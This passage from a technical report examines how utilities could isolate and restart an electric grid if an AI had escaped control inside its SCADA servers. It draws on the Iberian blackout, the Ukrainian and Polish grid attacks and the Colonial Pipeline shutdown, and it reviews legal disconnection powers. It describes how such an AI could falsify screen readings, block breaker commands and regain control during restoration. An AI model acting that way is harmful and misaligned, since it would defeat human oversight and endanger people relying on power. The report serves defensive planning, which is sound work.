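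Most large generators also run badly with almost no load, so the operator reconnects customers in small blocks. If the hydro plant's rotating machinery stores 300 megawatt-seconds, connecting a 5-megawatt block makes the frequency start to fall at about 0.4 hertz per second until the plant responds. The operator can't be sure beforehand how much power a block will draw. After a long outage, fridges and heaters all switch on together, so a block may draw far more than usual.

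Operators can grow several of these islands at once from different plants. To join two of them, they match the islands' frequencies, voltages and phase angles before closing the breaker between them. The combined island has more inertia, so it can take bigger blocks of load.

| Step | Telecoms and SCADA | Fuel | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the first unit | Almost none; the plant's own controls do the work | Water, diesel or gas | Plant staff |
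| Energise the cranking path | Voice contact; SCADA saves time | None beyond the first unit's | Crews at any substation without remote control |
| Start the larger station | Voice contact with the first plant | Gas, coal or nuclear fuel | Plant staff |
| Add customers | Constant contact between plants and local networks | More as demand grows | Many switching crews if SCADA is down |
| Join islands | Contact between both control rooms, and measurements from the substation that joins them | None extra | An operator at the synchronising equipment |

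Substations keep batteries to power their relays, telecoms and breaker coils. The batteries typically last from several hours to about a day, depending on their size, age and load, while a mobile phone mast may have only a few hours of backup power. A slow restart makes the remaining work harder, because once a substation's batteries are flat, a crew has to bring a generator before anyone can switch the breakers electrically.

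Gas is another weak point, since some of the compressors and processing plants that deliver it run on electricity. FERC and NERC recommend a joint restart plan for the gas and electricity industries, with restoring power to this equipment among the first priorities in each island. They also recommend storing gas away from the plants and considering batteries and direct-current ties as alternatives to the usual starting units. All these recommendations are voluntary.

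### What the standards require

NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* says that Britain's national system operator is legally required to be able to restore 60 percent of regional demand within 24 hours of a blackout and all of it within five days. The arrangements must be in place by 31 December 2026. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2026–27* applies the 24-hour target to each of seven regions, so a fast recovery in London could not make up for a slow one in Scotland.

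NERC's binding standards require operators to prepare for restoration but don't set a time limit for restoring power. Each transmission operator must have a restoration plan and verify at least every five years that the plan would work, which it may do by simulation. Black-start units must be tested at least once every three calendar years. The coordinators who oversee several operators must hold two restoration drills or simulations a year.

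None of these rules was written for a grid with an AI in its controls. A unit that passed its test two years ago may have a different controller now, or an AI may have changed the old one's settings. According to Digital Substation, the experts who investigated the Iberian blackout recommend mandatory black-start tests every three years and after significant changes to a plant's voltage regulator or protection systems. That would be closer to what an operator would need.

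### The Iberian restart, hour by hour

Rising voltage tripped Iberia's power plants on 28 April 2025 and left mainland Spain and Portugal without power at 12:33. An investigation published by La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, includes a detailed log of the recovery. All times here are in Spanish local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | Power from France reaches the Hernani substation in the Basque Country |
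| 13:04 | Morocco begins sending 100 megawatts to southern Spain |
| 13:07 | First customers reconnected in Irún, 31 megawatts |
| 13:35 | Second French supply reaches Catalonia |
| 14:34 | Southern island starts again after the Moroccan supply drops out |
| 14:46 | All nuclear plants have outside power for their own equipment |
| 15:14 | First thermal generating unit connects |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Operators join the main islands |
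| 22:30 | About half of demand restored |
| 00:30 | Madrid fully restored |
| 07:00 | 99.95 percent of demand restored |

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish system operator, reports that every substation on its transmission grid had power again by 04:00. That was more than 15 hours after the collapse, longer than some substation batteries last.

Spain restarted its grid from three main islands, all started with foreign power. France supported the islands in Catalonia and the Basque Country, and Morocco supported the one in the south. Smaller islands formed around hydro plants in the Duero valley, Galicia and Asturias-Cantabria. The foreign connections also steadied the frequency. The 31 megawatts of load in Irún hardly moved the frequency of the French grid. If a lone hydro plant storing 300 megawatt-seconds of kinetic energy had picked up the same load, its frequency would have started to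 fall at about 2.6 hertz per second, and the plant would probably have tripped.

Several Spanish plants that were required to start by themselves could not run stably, and they joined the restart only after power had arrived from another island. According to the investigation, this slowed the whole recovery. Local network companies also could not operate some substations remotely, even after the voltage had returned, and had to send crews. Those crews sometimes had trouble contacting their control centres because telecoms had failed too.

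If Spain had been isolated, it would have had to restart its grid from those unreliable plants. It probably could still have recovered, since some of the hydro islands did form, but no one can tell from the official log how long that would have taken.

Portugal came closer to a restart in isolation. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), it began with two black-start plants, the Castelo de Bode hydro plant and the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant, and got help from Spain later. REN (2025), the Portuguese grid operator, used Tapada do Outeiro to restore parts of Greater Porto. The first Spanish power arrived at 18:36, six hours after the blackout. By 23:00, 85 of the 89 Portuguese substations and switching stations were live, as REN reported in *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025), and the rest followed within about an hour and a half.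 Portugal therefore shows that a small country can begin a black start alone, though it finished with Spain's grid helping to keep its frequency stable.

Spain set up its committee to investigate the blackout on 30 April, after it had restored supply. The committee's cybersecurity group searched the control centres' records from the week before the blackout and found no sign of an attack. It also found that some companies did not collect their activity logs in one place and some had not separated their office and control networks well enough. Restarting before investigating did no harm because nothing hostile was in the control systems. If an AI had been on those servers, operators would have returned the grid to its control as they restored power overnight.

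### Texas, February 2021

Texas has not had to black-start its whole grid, but a winter storm in February 2021 showed that the units needed to do so might not work properly. The grid operator, ERCOT, cut off customers in time to prevent a total collapse. A press account, *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*, cites the official inquiry's finding that 82 percent of the state's 28 black-start units suffered an outage or some other loss of output during the storm. All 28 used natural gas as their main fuel.

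*Texas' "failsafe" generators failed, risking weeks-long catastrophe* (De Chant, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal count in which 9 of the 13 primary units and 6 of the 15 secondary units had trouble, or 54 percent altogether. The official figure is higher, probably because it also covers milder problems. A black start could still have worked, because the units did not all stop at once and a restart doesn't need every one of them. But operators choose backup units on the assumption that they won't fail for the same reasons as the primary ones, and here cold weather and fuel shortages affected both groups.

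The problem also occurs outside Texas. Texas RE's *Blackstart Capability Study* reports that 155 units capable of black start in the eastern North American grid became unavailable during a storm in December 2022.

FERC and NERC later confirmed that ERCOT had used simulation to check that its plan included enough starting units. The result of such a simulation depends on which units it assumes will start. FERC and NERC recommend that plants with a backup fuel, usually oil stored on site, prove that they can start on that fuel alone. If most of a region's black-start plants used one supplier's AI, they would share another weakness, whatever fuel they burned.

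### Plum Island

In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a research programme called RADICS to develop tools for restarting a grid when utilities can't trust their instruments, as operators in Spain and Texas could. According to Daily Energy Insider, the programme's goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack.

The best-documented exercise took place from 1 to 7 November 2018 on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island. Defense One (2018) reports that researchers put part of the island on its own grid. In the scenario, a cyberattack had left the country without power for weeks. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* describes how engineers from real utilities ran two mock utilities and had to restart the system from a generator, substation by substation, while new attacks continued. The engineers also had to bring power to a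 critical site from the one utility still operating. A team of security researchers worked alongside them to keep that utility running and free of malware.

The exercise used live 13,200-volt lines. E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* reports that it tested seven research projects, and that programme manager Walter Weiss kept adding obstacles to find out where each tool failed.

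Much of the work went into finding out the grid's actual condition. Attackers who control the data can make a dead area look as if it has power, so nobody tries to restore it. DARPA says its tools gave responders "ground truth" about the grid, in a 2021 text that appears in Law in Action's *The Nightmare of Keeping the Lights On*. T&D World describes one of these tools, a system from the association of US rural electric cooperatives that combines sensors with network monitoring and doesn't rely on the grid's usual communications. An operator facing an AI on its control servers would need a similar tool.

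The published evidence of success is thin. A vendor's case study, *DARPA strengthens electrical grid cyberattack detection and recovery with Red Balloon Security*, says the company's software helped defend a test grid of 17 substations and three generators against simulated attacks. It gives no failure rate, and the vendor had a product to sell. The finding that some tools were unsuitable may be more useful. Tim Yardley, whose University of Illinois team built the test site, said some of them relied on assumptions that "likely wouldn't hold" in a real emergency, according to the Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*.

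A national grid is also much larger than seventeen small substations. Portugal alone had 89 to re-energise, at much higher voltages and over distances where the reactive power of unloaded lines becomes a serious problem. The attackers on Plum Island were people following the rules of an exercise. T&D World points out that nobody has yet attempted a real restart involving several utilities after a cyberattack, without power, phones or the internet. The US Energy Department has since turned the exercises into regular training for utilities, called Liberty Eclipse.

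### Rebuilding the controls first

Whether a sector shutdown can be reversed depends on black start, the ability to restart a grid without outside power. If a utility has this ability, a failed attempt at islanding leaves its customers without supply for hours or days. Otherwise, they may have to wait until a neighbouring utility is willing to reconnect, and the neighbour has good reason to refuse while the AI is still in the utility's systems.

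An AI on the grid's control servers could keep running through a blackout, because control rooms have their own batteries and generators. Even if those servers lost power, the normal restoration plan would switch the AI back on early. Operators need control centres and telecoms sites to restart the grid, so these are among the first places they reconnect. The AI would then gain control of more of the grid with each substation that came back.

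The utility therefore has to rebuild its controls before it relies on them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping offline copies of firmware, settings and procedures, and storing spare equipment where crews can reach it quickly. The first system that crews rebuild may operate very differently from normal and may include manual work.

This advice and the steps of a black start together suggest the following order of steps when an AI is on the utility's own servers. The order is an inference, and nobody has tested it against an AI.

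1. Keep the outside data links and tie lines disconnected.
2. Disconnect the suspect servers from the substations and shut them down, including their backup power. Set them aside for investigators.
3. Choose one black-start plant and one cranking path. Rebuild the controllers and relays along it from the offline copies, and compare the settings with a printed record.
4. Start the plant. Supply hospitals, waterworks and telecoms sites along the path, with staff at the substations taking orders by voice.
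5. Rebuild each further substation before power reaches it, and join two islands only when crews have rebuilt both.
6. Bring new control servers into service, and restore outside data links last, after specialists have neutralised the AI.

The third step keeps the first stage small because rebuilding every substation would take too long. Suppose a crew needs eight hours to rebuild and test one substation. Twenty crews would need about 40 hours to finish all 89 of Portugal's substations, and by then most of the batteries would be flat. The same crews could finish a path of six substations in eight hours. At less important sites, technicians could disconnect the control link, check the relay settings and operate the breakers by hand, leaving the full rebuild for later. This is faster but riskier, because a relay with altered firmware might display the correct settings without applying them.

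In the cloud-hosted case, the utility can probably keep its own servers after checking them for changes the AI left behind, but it still has to restart without the vendor's remote help. The vendor-wide case is harder because the newest offline copies may contain the same AI, in which case crews would need an older version or equipment that works without it. Several neighbouring utilities might also lose power at the same time, so that none could send the first power as France and Morocco did.

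## Whether the means of isolation can be kept out of the AI's control

Rebuilding a grid's controls from clean copies achieves little if the AI can reconnect itself to each substation as crews finish it. The fourth of the six premises is therefore that the means of isolation must not depend on anything the AI can change. That includes the software that sends commands, relay settings, network configurations, backup power supplies with a network connection and the readings on an operator's screen.

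How much the AI can change differs between the three cases. In the operator-hosted case, the utility should assume that the AI can use or falsify anything the control servers can reach. A cloud-hosted AI can change only the systems it has broken into, but staff may not know which systems those are. In the vendor-wide case, the supplier's product might be a relay or a firewall, so the AI could be running inside the device meant to isolate it.

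### Six links in every cut

To cut a connection, somebody or something has to detect trouble, decide to disconnect, send the order and move a switch. The switch needs energy, and somebody has to confirm that the connection is gone. An AI that controls any part of this process may be able to prevent the cut, reverse it or make it look as if it happened. The table breaks down five ways of cutting a connection, based on how such equipment usually works.

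| Link | Breaker opened through SCADA | Breaker opened by a microprocessor relay | Breaker opened by hand | Firewall rule | Unplugged cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Digital: readings on a screen | Digital: the relay turns current and voltage into numbers | Local instruments | Digital: traffic logs | Often a digital alarm |
| Decision | A person relying on the screen | Digital: settings and firmware | A person | A person or software | A person |
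| Communication | Digital: servers, telecoms, substation controller | A wire in the substation, or a digital network in newer ones | Voice | Digital: management network | Voice, or none |
| Actuator | Trip coil and spring | Trip coil and spring | Lever and spring | Digital: the firewall's software | A hand |
| Power supply | Substation battery | Substation battery | Energy stored in the spring | Mains or backup supply | None |
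| Confirmation | Digital: a symbol on the screen | Digital, plus an indicator on the breaker | A visible gap in a switch | Digital: the firewall's own report | A loose plug |

When operators open a breaker through SCADA, an AI on the control servers could discard the command and still show the breaker as open, even if the breaker itself works. A relay can trip the breaker without a command from the control room, so the AI would have to change the relay's settings to stop it. Many utilities let engineers change those settings remotely.

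Operating a breaker "by hand" can mean several things. On some relays, the open button on the front panel is an input to the relay's software. A switch on a local panel that sends battery current straight to the trip coil avoids the software but needs a charged battery. A mechanical trip on the breaker releases the latch directly, without software or battery power.

The contacts of a high-voltage breaker usually separate inside a sealed chamber, where nobody can see them, so crews also open an isolating switch next to the breaker, whose blades separate in plain view. They have to open the breaker first, because an isolating switch cannot interrupt a heavy current. They also have to stop the AI from closing the breaker again. Most substations have a selector that blocks remote commands when a technician turns it to "local", but in some the selector only signals the software to ignore them,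 so disconnecting the wires to the closing coil is safer.

A firewall rule is the weakest of the five because every part it depends on, except the power supply, can be digital. Pulling a cable is the simplest, but it guarantees only that one connection is gone.

### Ukraine in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which relies on interviews with staff at the time, the attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. People operated the breakers remotely, using tools and control software that the companies' own staff could have used.

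The attackers also made recovery harder by locking operators out of their workstations, erasing software, disabling communication equipment in the substations and scheduling the servers' backup power supplies to switch off. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, wrote that the attackers had been able to "blind system dispatchers". The attackers had reached every digital link in the SCADA column of the table, so operators could not have closed the breakers from the control room even if they had regained their screens.

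*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), puts the number of disconnected substations at 27 or more and describes that figure as too low. One of the power companies alone had reported 30 substations disconnected for three hours. *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), by CyOTE, a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, puts the total at more than 50.

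Crews went to the substations and restored power by hand within six hours. *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016) reported that they could do this because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. Staff also disconnected infected workstations and servers from the grid, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Without the manual controls, customers might have waited until technicians had replaced the damaged equipment. Two months later, the companies were still operating under constraints.

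The Ukrainian crews were closing breakers that attackers had opened, whereas a utility isolating an AI would mostly be opening them. Opening a breaker by hand is usually easier than closing one, because a closed breaker already stores the energy it needs to open. But the equipment affected in Ukraine was on local networks, at 110 kilovolts and below, and the main transmission lines between two utilities may end at substations much further from the nearest crew.

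### Kyiv in 2016

A year later, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation in Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university teaching notes, describes it as the first known malware designed specifically for grid equipment. It could use four industrial protocols. Staff again restored the supply manually.

Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos later reassessed the event as a "protection-focused attack", in the words of his paper's title. *Thrice Is Nice*, a presentation on the Ukrainian attacks, cites the paper. Disabling a protective relay doesn't cut off anyone's power, but it leaves equipment unprotected when crews close the breakers again. A short circuit that the relay would have cleared in a fraction of a second can then wreck the equipment. This kind of attack therefore makes manual restoration, which had worked so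 well in 2015, risky.

Crews who open tie lines to contain an AI run less of that risk than crews who close them. Still, the lines inside the new island need working relays as soon as it forms. A utility could keep a second relay, either from another maker or without software, on each of its most important lines and have crews test it before they close anything.

### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar sites, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, found that they had damaged the controllers that connect the wind and solar sites to the local grid companies. The grid companies lost remote control of the sites, which went on generating. The attackers also disabled protective relays in two cases. CERT Polska said that even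 losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time.

At each site, the attackers had gained control of the one device that served as both the firewall and the gateway for remote access. Many sites had segmented their networks, but whoever administered that device could cross the boundaries between segments or remove them. A site manager who tried to isolate the equipment with a firewall rule would have been relying on a device the attackers controlled.

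The plant heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Attackers stole data from it for months and then tried to erase its computers, but security software blocked the attempt and the heat stayed on.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, was disrupted more. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the plant's industrial controllers stopped at about 7 a.m. and that passwords prevented staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down. Because contractors were doing maintenance at the time, staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake, and they reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day.

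Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. The recovery began at about 7:30, but the intruder remained active in the plant's network until about 10:10. Someone determined to keep the turbine off could have used that time to stop the controllers again. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which made it harder to find out what had happened. A plant that suspects an AI is responsible should cut its connections and, if it can, copy the logs before it restores anything.

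The attackers entered through a private mobile network that the local grid company used to communicate with equipment at many sites. One controller at the plant had a built-in modem for this network, so a technician could not have cut the connection by unplugging an outside cable. Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, described part of the investigation as a hunt through "infrastructure that was assumed to be isolated", according to Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026). His team now advises operators to trust such a network no more than the internet if they cannot check its security themselves.

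Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos name a different Russian group, Sandworm. It also reports a suspicion that a language model helped write the destructive program used at the manufacturer. Otherwise, the published accounts describe human attackers.

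None of these attackers was trying to stop a utility from disconnecting itself, so the incidents are indirect evidence about an AI that would try to. They do show that attackers can reach each kind of digital link in the table. People on site could still operate the equipment, by hand in Ukraine and by reloading the controllers in Poland.

### Moving links out of digital reach

After the 2015 attack, CISA advised operators to plan as if the control system were working against the plant's safe operation. That scenario matches the case of an operator-hosted AI almost exactly, although CISA did not write the advice with AI in mind.

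The main defence for network cuts is a separate management network. Engineers configure firewalls and switches through a dedicated port on each device, from workstations they use for nothing else, over cables that carry no other traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this wherever possible, and says operators should disable remote access to the management network from any less trusted one. An AI on a SCADA server would then have no ordinary route to the firewall's settings. It might still find a flaw in the firewall's software, so a separate management network makes a firewall rule harder for the AI to undo but doesn't put the rule entirely out of its control.

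A hard-wired trip runs a dedicated pair of wires from a button to the breaker's trip coil, like the emergency stop on a factory machine. No software handles the signal, so an AI can't block or imitate it. The wires are practical within a substation or a power plant, but few utilities would string them for 100 kilometres. For distant substations, an operator has to send a person or use a telecoms link.

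Some equipment accepts new settings only after a technician on site has turned a key or moved a switch. This protects a relay or controller against remote changes only if the hardware enforces it. In Booz Allen's test, a local control setting stopped the AI models from starting a motor remotely. However, every legitimate change then requires a site visit, which is one reason utilities began changing settings remotely.

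Other limits only look physical. E-ISAC and SANS suggest giving each operator workstation control over only some of the breakers, for instance those in the east, but they expect attackers to respond by sending commands without using the workstation. An AI on the server behind the workstations could probably do the same.

### Consequence-driven engineering

No utility can afford to protect everything it owns with wires, keys and crews. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory has developed consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, a method for choosing what to protect this way. Owners begin with the functions that must not fail and work out precisely how the plant delivers them. They then redesign the plant so that no digital command can cause the worst failures, and leave the rest of the system connected.

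Suppose a utility applies this to a tie line between two grids. Opening the line at the wrong moment would be disruptive, but closing it while the grids are out of step could damage generators in both. The utility could wire a non-digital relay into the closing circuit that lets the breaker close only when the voltages on either side match. An AI could still send a close command at a dangerous moment, but the relay would block current to the closing coil.

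Steffenson, who manages work on protecting critical functions at the laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that AI has made this kind of redesign urgent. For three decades, he writes, defenders have caught up each time attackers gained an advantage, but that works only while the gap stays small enough to close. He takes the thousands of serious software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found as a sign that AI is opening the gap faster than defenders can close it. He still considers digital security necessary but no longer sufficient, and he adds that its rising costs make a one-time redesign more competitive.

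Steffenson is promoting his own laboratory's method and gives no cost figures. The evidence on digital defences is also mixed. Security software protected the large Polish plant, and Irregular found no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. The tools that find flaws for attackers also help owners fix them. But a utility isolates its systems once its digital defences have failed, so it makes little sense for isolation to depend on the same kind of technology. Gruetzemacher, approaching the question from the AI side, similarly recommends a physical, human-controlled means of rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure.

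### Which way a switch should fail

An AI might stop a sector from being isolated by disabling the equipment that disconnects it. Engineers can prevent this with a switch that disconnects when it loses power or its control signal. The term "open" is confusing here, because an open electrical switch blocks current, while a firewall that "fails open" lets all traffic through. For containment, a switch should fail open and a firewall should fail closed.

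Most high-voltage breakers need current in the trip coil to open, so a dead battery leaves them closed. Some switchgear instead has a coil that holds the breaker closed only while current flows, so a hidden AI could not keep it closed by draining the battery.

The drawback is that ordinary faults would open lines too. PJM would have to open 212 lines to separate from its neighbours. If each had a holding circuit that failed once every 50 years, PJM would lose a tie line by accident about four times a year. It could probably cope, because operators plan for the loss of any single line. But an AI that could interrupt the holding current at many substations at once would have a simple way to cause a blackout.

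The Polish attacks illustrate both kinds of failure. At the wind and solar sites, the generators stayed as they were and kept supplying electricity after their controllers were damaged. At the smaller heat and power plant, the turbine stopped when its controllers stopped working. Stopping may have been safer for the machinery, but it gave the attackers the shutdown they wanted.

A reasonable compromise is to have data links disconnect when they fail and tie lines stay as they are until a person opens them. E-ISAC and SANS recommend a version of this for remote access, in which the connection ends automatically after a set time and can be ended sooner by hand. A vendor would then need someone at the utility to renew the access, and an AI that disabled the renewal system would only cut off its own access. Owners should also check what their network devices do without power, because some have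 a bypass that joins the two sides so that a failed device doesn't interrupt the plant.

### When the readings are false

An AI can exploit even a hand-operated switch by misleading the person who decides when to use it. If the AI controls the screens, it could show a healthy grid while it trips power plants elsewhere, or invent a disturbance so that staff island the grid for no reason or open the wrong lines. At the smaller Polish plant, nobody needed to falsify a reading because the maintenance work already offered an innocent explanation.

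Some checks on an electrical grid don't pass through any server. A standalone meter plugged into a wall socket shows the local frequency. A synchroscope, an instrument with a rotating needle, compares the voltage waves on the two sides of an open breaker. If the two grids are separate and their frequencies differ by 0.02 hertz, the needle turns once every 50 seconds. If it stands still, another alternating-current line, perhaps one the operators forgot, is probably still connecting them.

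These instruments show whether the grids are separate, but not what the AI is doing inside the island. For that, staff need readings from many substations, either from people on the telephone or from independent sensors like those DARPA tested in its RADICS programme. An AI may be able to imitate a colleague's voice on the telephone, so staff could ring back on a known number or use code words from a printed list.

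### People who can still do it

Manual switching also requires people who know how to do it, and a utility that automates its substations has fewer of them every year. Polish wind and solar substations are typically unmanned. If crews in Ukraine restored 50 substations in six hours and each visit took 90 minutes including the drive, they would have needed about 13 crews. Four crews would have taken nearly 20 hours. After the switching, staff have to stay at the important sites or keep returning to them for as long as the control servers are off.

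E-ISAC and SANS call for rehearsals of cutting remote access and separating control systems from other networks, and for plans to run on manual operation alone. This need not take much practice. If a utility with 60 isolation points had each of its 30 technicians operate four points a year, every point would be tested twice. The drills would also reveal rusted handles and missing keys.

Some manual controls may no longer exist. The Ukrainian companies could switch to theirs partly because they had not modernised all their equipment. A utility replacing old switchgear can specify a mechanical trip and a lockable isolating switch in the new equipment, which costs much less than adding them later.

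### Letting an AI choose the cut

Working out how to divide a large grid is computationally hard, which gives utilities a reason to use AI for it. Some of the machine-learning methods that Sami and Naeini survey are used to choose corrective actions during a cascade, such as load shedding and islanding. They are attractive mainly because they are fast, whereas conventional optimisation can take minutes.

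If the AI that has escaped control also chooses where to split the grid, the utility has designed its isolation to depend on the AI it needs to isolate. This is true even when people operate every switch, because the plan they follow may leave substations the AI controls on both sides of the split. Having a second AI from another supplier choose the split would be better, but it would still depend on measurements that the first could falsify.

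A utility can keep most of the benefit by calculating the cuts in advance. The AI proposes cuts for a summer peak, a winter peak and a mild day, engineers test them with separate software, and the control room keeps the results on paper so that operators don't need the AI during an emergency. A prepared cut will fit the actual power flows less well than one calculated at the time, so the utility may have to disconnect more customers.

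The AI might already have been unreliable when it drew up the plan. Engineers can catch the most important error by using a list and a map to check that every substation the AI can command is on the same side of the cut. They are less likely to notice a cut that looks balanced but would leave the grid unstable minutes later, so they also need the separate simulation.

### A test for each isolation point

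A utility could check whether a person with no working network can open each device in its isolation plan, see that it is open and keep it open. The assessments below assume that the AI controls the SCADA servers and the network management system.

| Means of cutting | Open it | See that it is open | Keep it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker through SCADA | No | No | No |
| Breaker through a microprocessor relay | Only if the relay's software cooperates | Partly, from the indicator on the breaker | No, while remote closing still works |
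| Breaker and isolating switch by hand | Yes | Yes, from the gap between the blades | Yes, with a padlock and the closing circuit disconnected |
| Firewall rule | No | No | No |
| Unplugged cable | Yes | Yes, for that cable | Yes, if staff lock the cabinet or remove the cable |

"No working network" has to mean that the telephones, the electronic locks on the substation gate and the server that stores the switching instructions are also down. A technician can't open the breaker if the gate won't unlock. The most convincing test is a drill during planned maintenance, in which staff switch off those services and send a crew with a key, a torch and printed instructions.

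A utility can keep using devices that fail the test, since a firewall still stops many attackers, but it shouldn't count them as isolation points against an AI that may control them. Devices that pass may still be slow to use. Booz Allen's fastest run reached the control zone in 16 minutes, while a crew might need two hours to drive to a remote tie line. Utilities therefore need people stationed near the few most important switches, with permission to open them.

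## Who may order a disconnection, and how quickly

A technician needs an order to open a tie-line breaker, or permission to act without one. The fifth premise of containment is that someone has the authority to give that order and gives it in time. This is hard to meet because people with broader legal powers usually act more slowly.

### Decision times from relays to governments

| Who or what decides | Usual time | Example |
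|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | A fraction of a second | In 2016 a relay cut South Australia off about 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm reduced its output, according to AEMO |
| Load-shedding relay | Under a second once the frequency reaches the threshold | The EU's demand connection code (2016/1388) allows the relay 0.15 seconds, and the breaker needs a little more |
| Control-room operator | Minutes | NERC's standards allow at most 30 minutes to correct an overload that could spread across the grid |
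| Company | An hour or more | Colonial Pipeline stopped its pipeline about 70 minutes after finding a ransom note, its chief executive told the US Senate |
| Government | Hours to days | In February 2021 the US Department of Energy granted an emergency request from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, on the day it arrived |

In Booz Allen's test on real control equipment, the fastest AI run reached the control zone in 16 minutes. Alert control-room operators could have acted in that time, but any government, or a company that needed an hour, would have been too late.

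Relays are fast enough, but they respond only to electrical conditions. The staff on duty are therefore the quickest decision-makers who could recognise a software failure. All these times are counted from when somebody notices the problem, and an AI on the control servers could delay that for weeks.

### Colonial Pipeline

The Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Texas to the north-eastern United States. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, testified to the Senate a month later that the employee told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt. He said staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5:55 and confirmed at 6:10 that all 5,500 miles had stopped.

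Blount said the company wanted to keep the malware out of the network that runs the pipeline. It shut the pipeline down without waiting to find out whether the attackers had already reached that network. No official had ordered the shutdown. The decision didn't need a board meeting either, because a supervisor in the control centre could stop the pipeline.

The physical shutdown took only about 15 of the 70 minutes, so faster valves would have saved little time. Mandiant, the security company that investigated the breach, traced the attackers' first known login to 29 April, eight days before the shutdown. An AI could have used those eight days to copy itself elsewhere before anyone considered cutting a link.

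Restarting the pipeline was much harder than stopping it. Colonial began the restart on the afternoon of 12 May, more than five days after the shutdown. A year later, the US pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, alleging that the company had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had made the national disruption worse.

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown is good evidence that a company will disconnect on suspicion, without being legally required to. It is weaker evidence about electric utilities, because a pipeline can stop with fuel inside it, while a utility that opens its tie lines must immediately balance supply and demand on its own. Colonial also knew for certain that something was wrong because the attackers left a ransom note, which an AI would have no reason to do.

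### United States

Grid operators already have the authority to cut electrical connections quickly. NERC's standards require each transmission operator to keep its area reliable, by acting itself or by instructing others. Reliability coordinators have the same duty over wider regions. A power company that receives such an instruction must follow it unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. Operators use this authority to open lines and disconnect customers without asking any government for permission.

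A utility can also unplug its own data links, but other NERC standards require it to send live data to its coordinator, so a complete network cut might violate them. It could agree beforehand which readings to give by telephone.

The federal powers are wider and slower. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can act during a war or an emergency caused by a shortage of electricity, equipment or fuel, or by "other causes". The secretary may order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, exchange or transmission of power, but the section doesn't list disconnection. It would help an isolated region keep its power plants running, but officials could also try to use it to force a utility that had islanded itself to reconnect.

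Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, fits an AI failure better. The president must first declare a grid security emergency in writing. The energy secretary may then order whatever emergency measures are needed to protect or restore the grid, without notice or a hearing. These measures could include disconnecting data links as well as power lines. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can reissue it if the president renews the declaration.

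Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president, in a national emergency, close radio stations and other equipment that emits radio waves. Closing wired networks requires a proclamation of war or the threat of war. A president could therefore shut down a utility's radio links more easily than the fibre that carries most of its commands.

### European Union and Australia

The European emergency and restoration code, Regulation 2017/2196, requires each system operator to prepare a defence plan that includes automatic load shedding and manual procedures. Network companies and large power plants must carry out the operator's instructions without undue delay.

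The code also lets an operator manually disconnect a line to another country if it coordinates with neighbouring operators and doesn't push the rest of the grid into an emergency or a blackout. It may act without coordinating only in exceptional circumstances, when the grid is outside its security limits and people or equipment are in danger. It then has 30 days to write a report justifying the decision. An operator that suspected an AI failure but saw normal flows on its lines would probably not meet that exception, so it would have to coordinate with its neighbours first.

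Under the risk-preparedness regulation, 2019/941, a national authority declares an electricity crisis after consulting the system operator, and informs neighbouring countries and the European Commission. A crisis is a significant shortage of electricity or a situation in which customers cannot be supplied. The regulation organises help and limits interference with the market, but it is of little use in the first hour of an AI failure.

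Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act goes further than either. The home affairs minister can authorise directions to a company if an incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security, the company is unwilling or unable to respond properly, and no other regulatory system can deal with the incident. As a last resort, the Australian Signals Directorate may step in and operate on the company's computers if the prime minister and the defence minister agree.

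That last power would be useful against an AI that a utility's own staff could not remove. But three ministers have to agree, and the government must normally consult the company first, so the power is better suited to neutralising the AI over several days than to the first disconnection.

### United Kingdom

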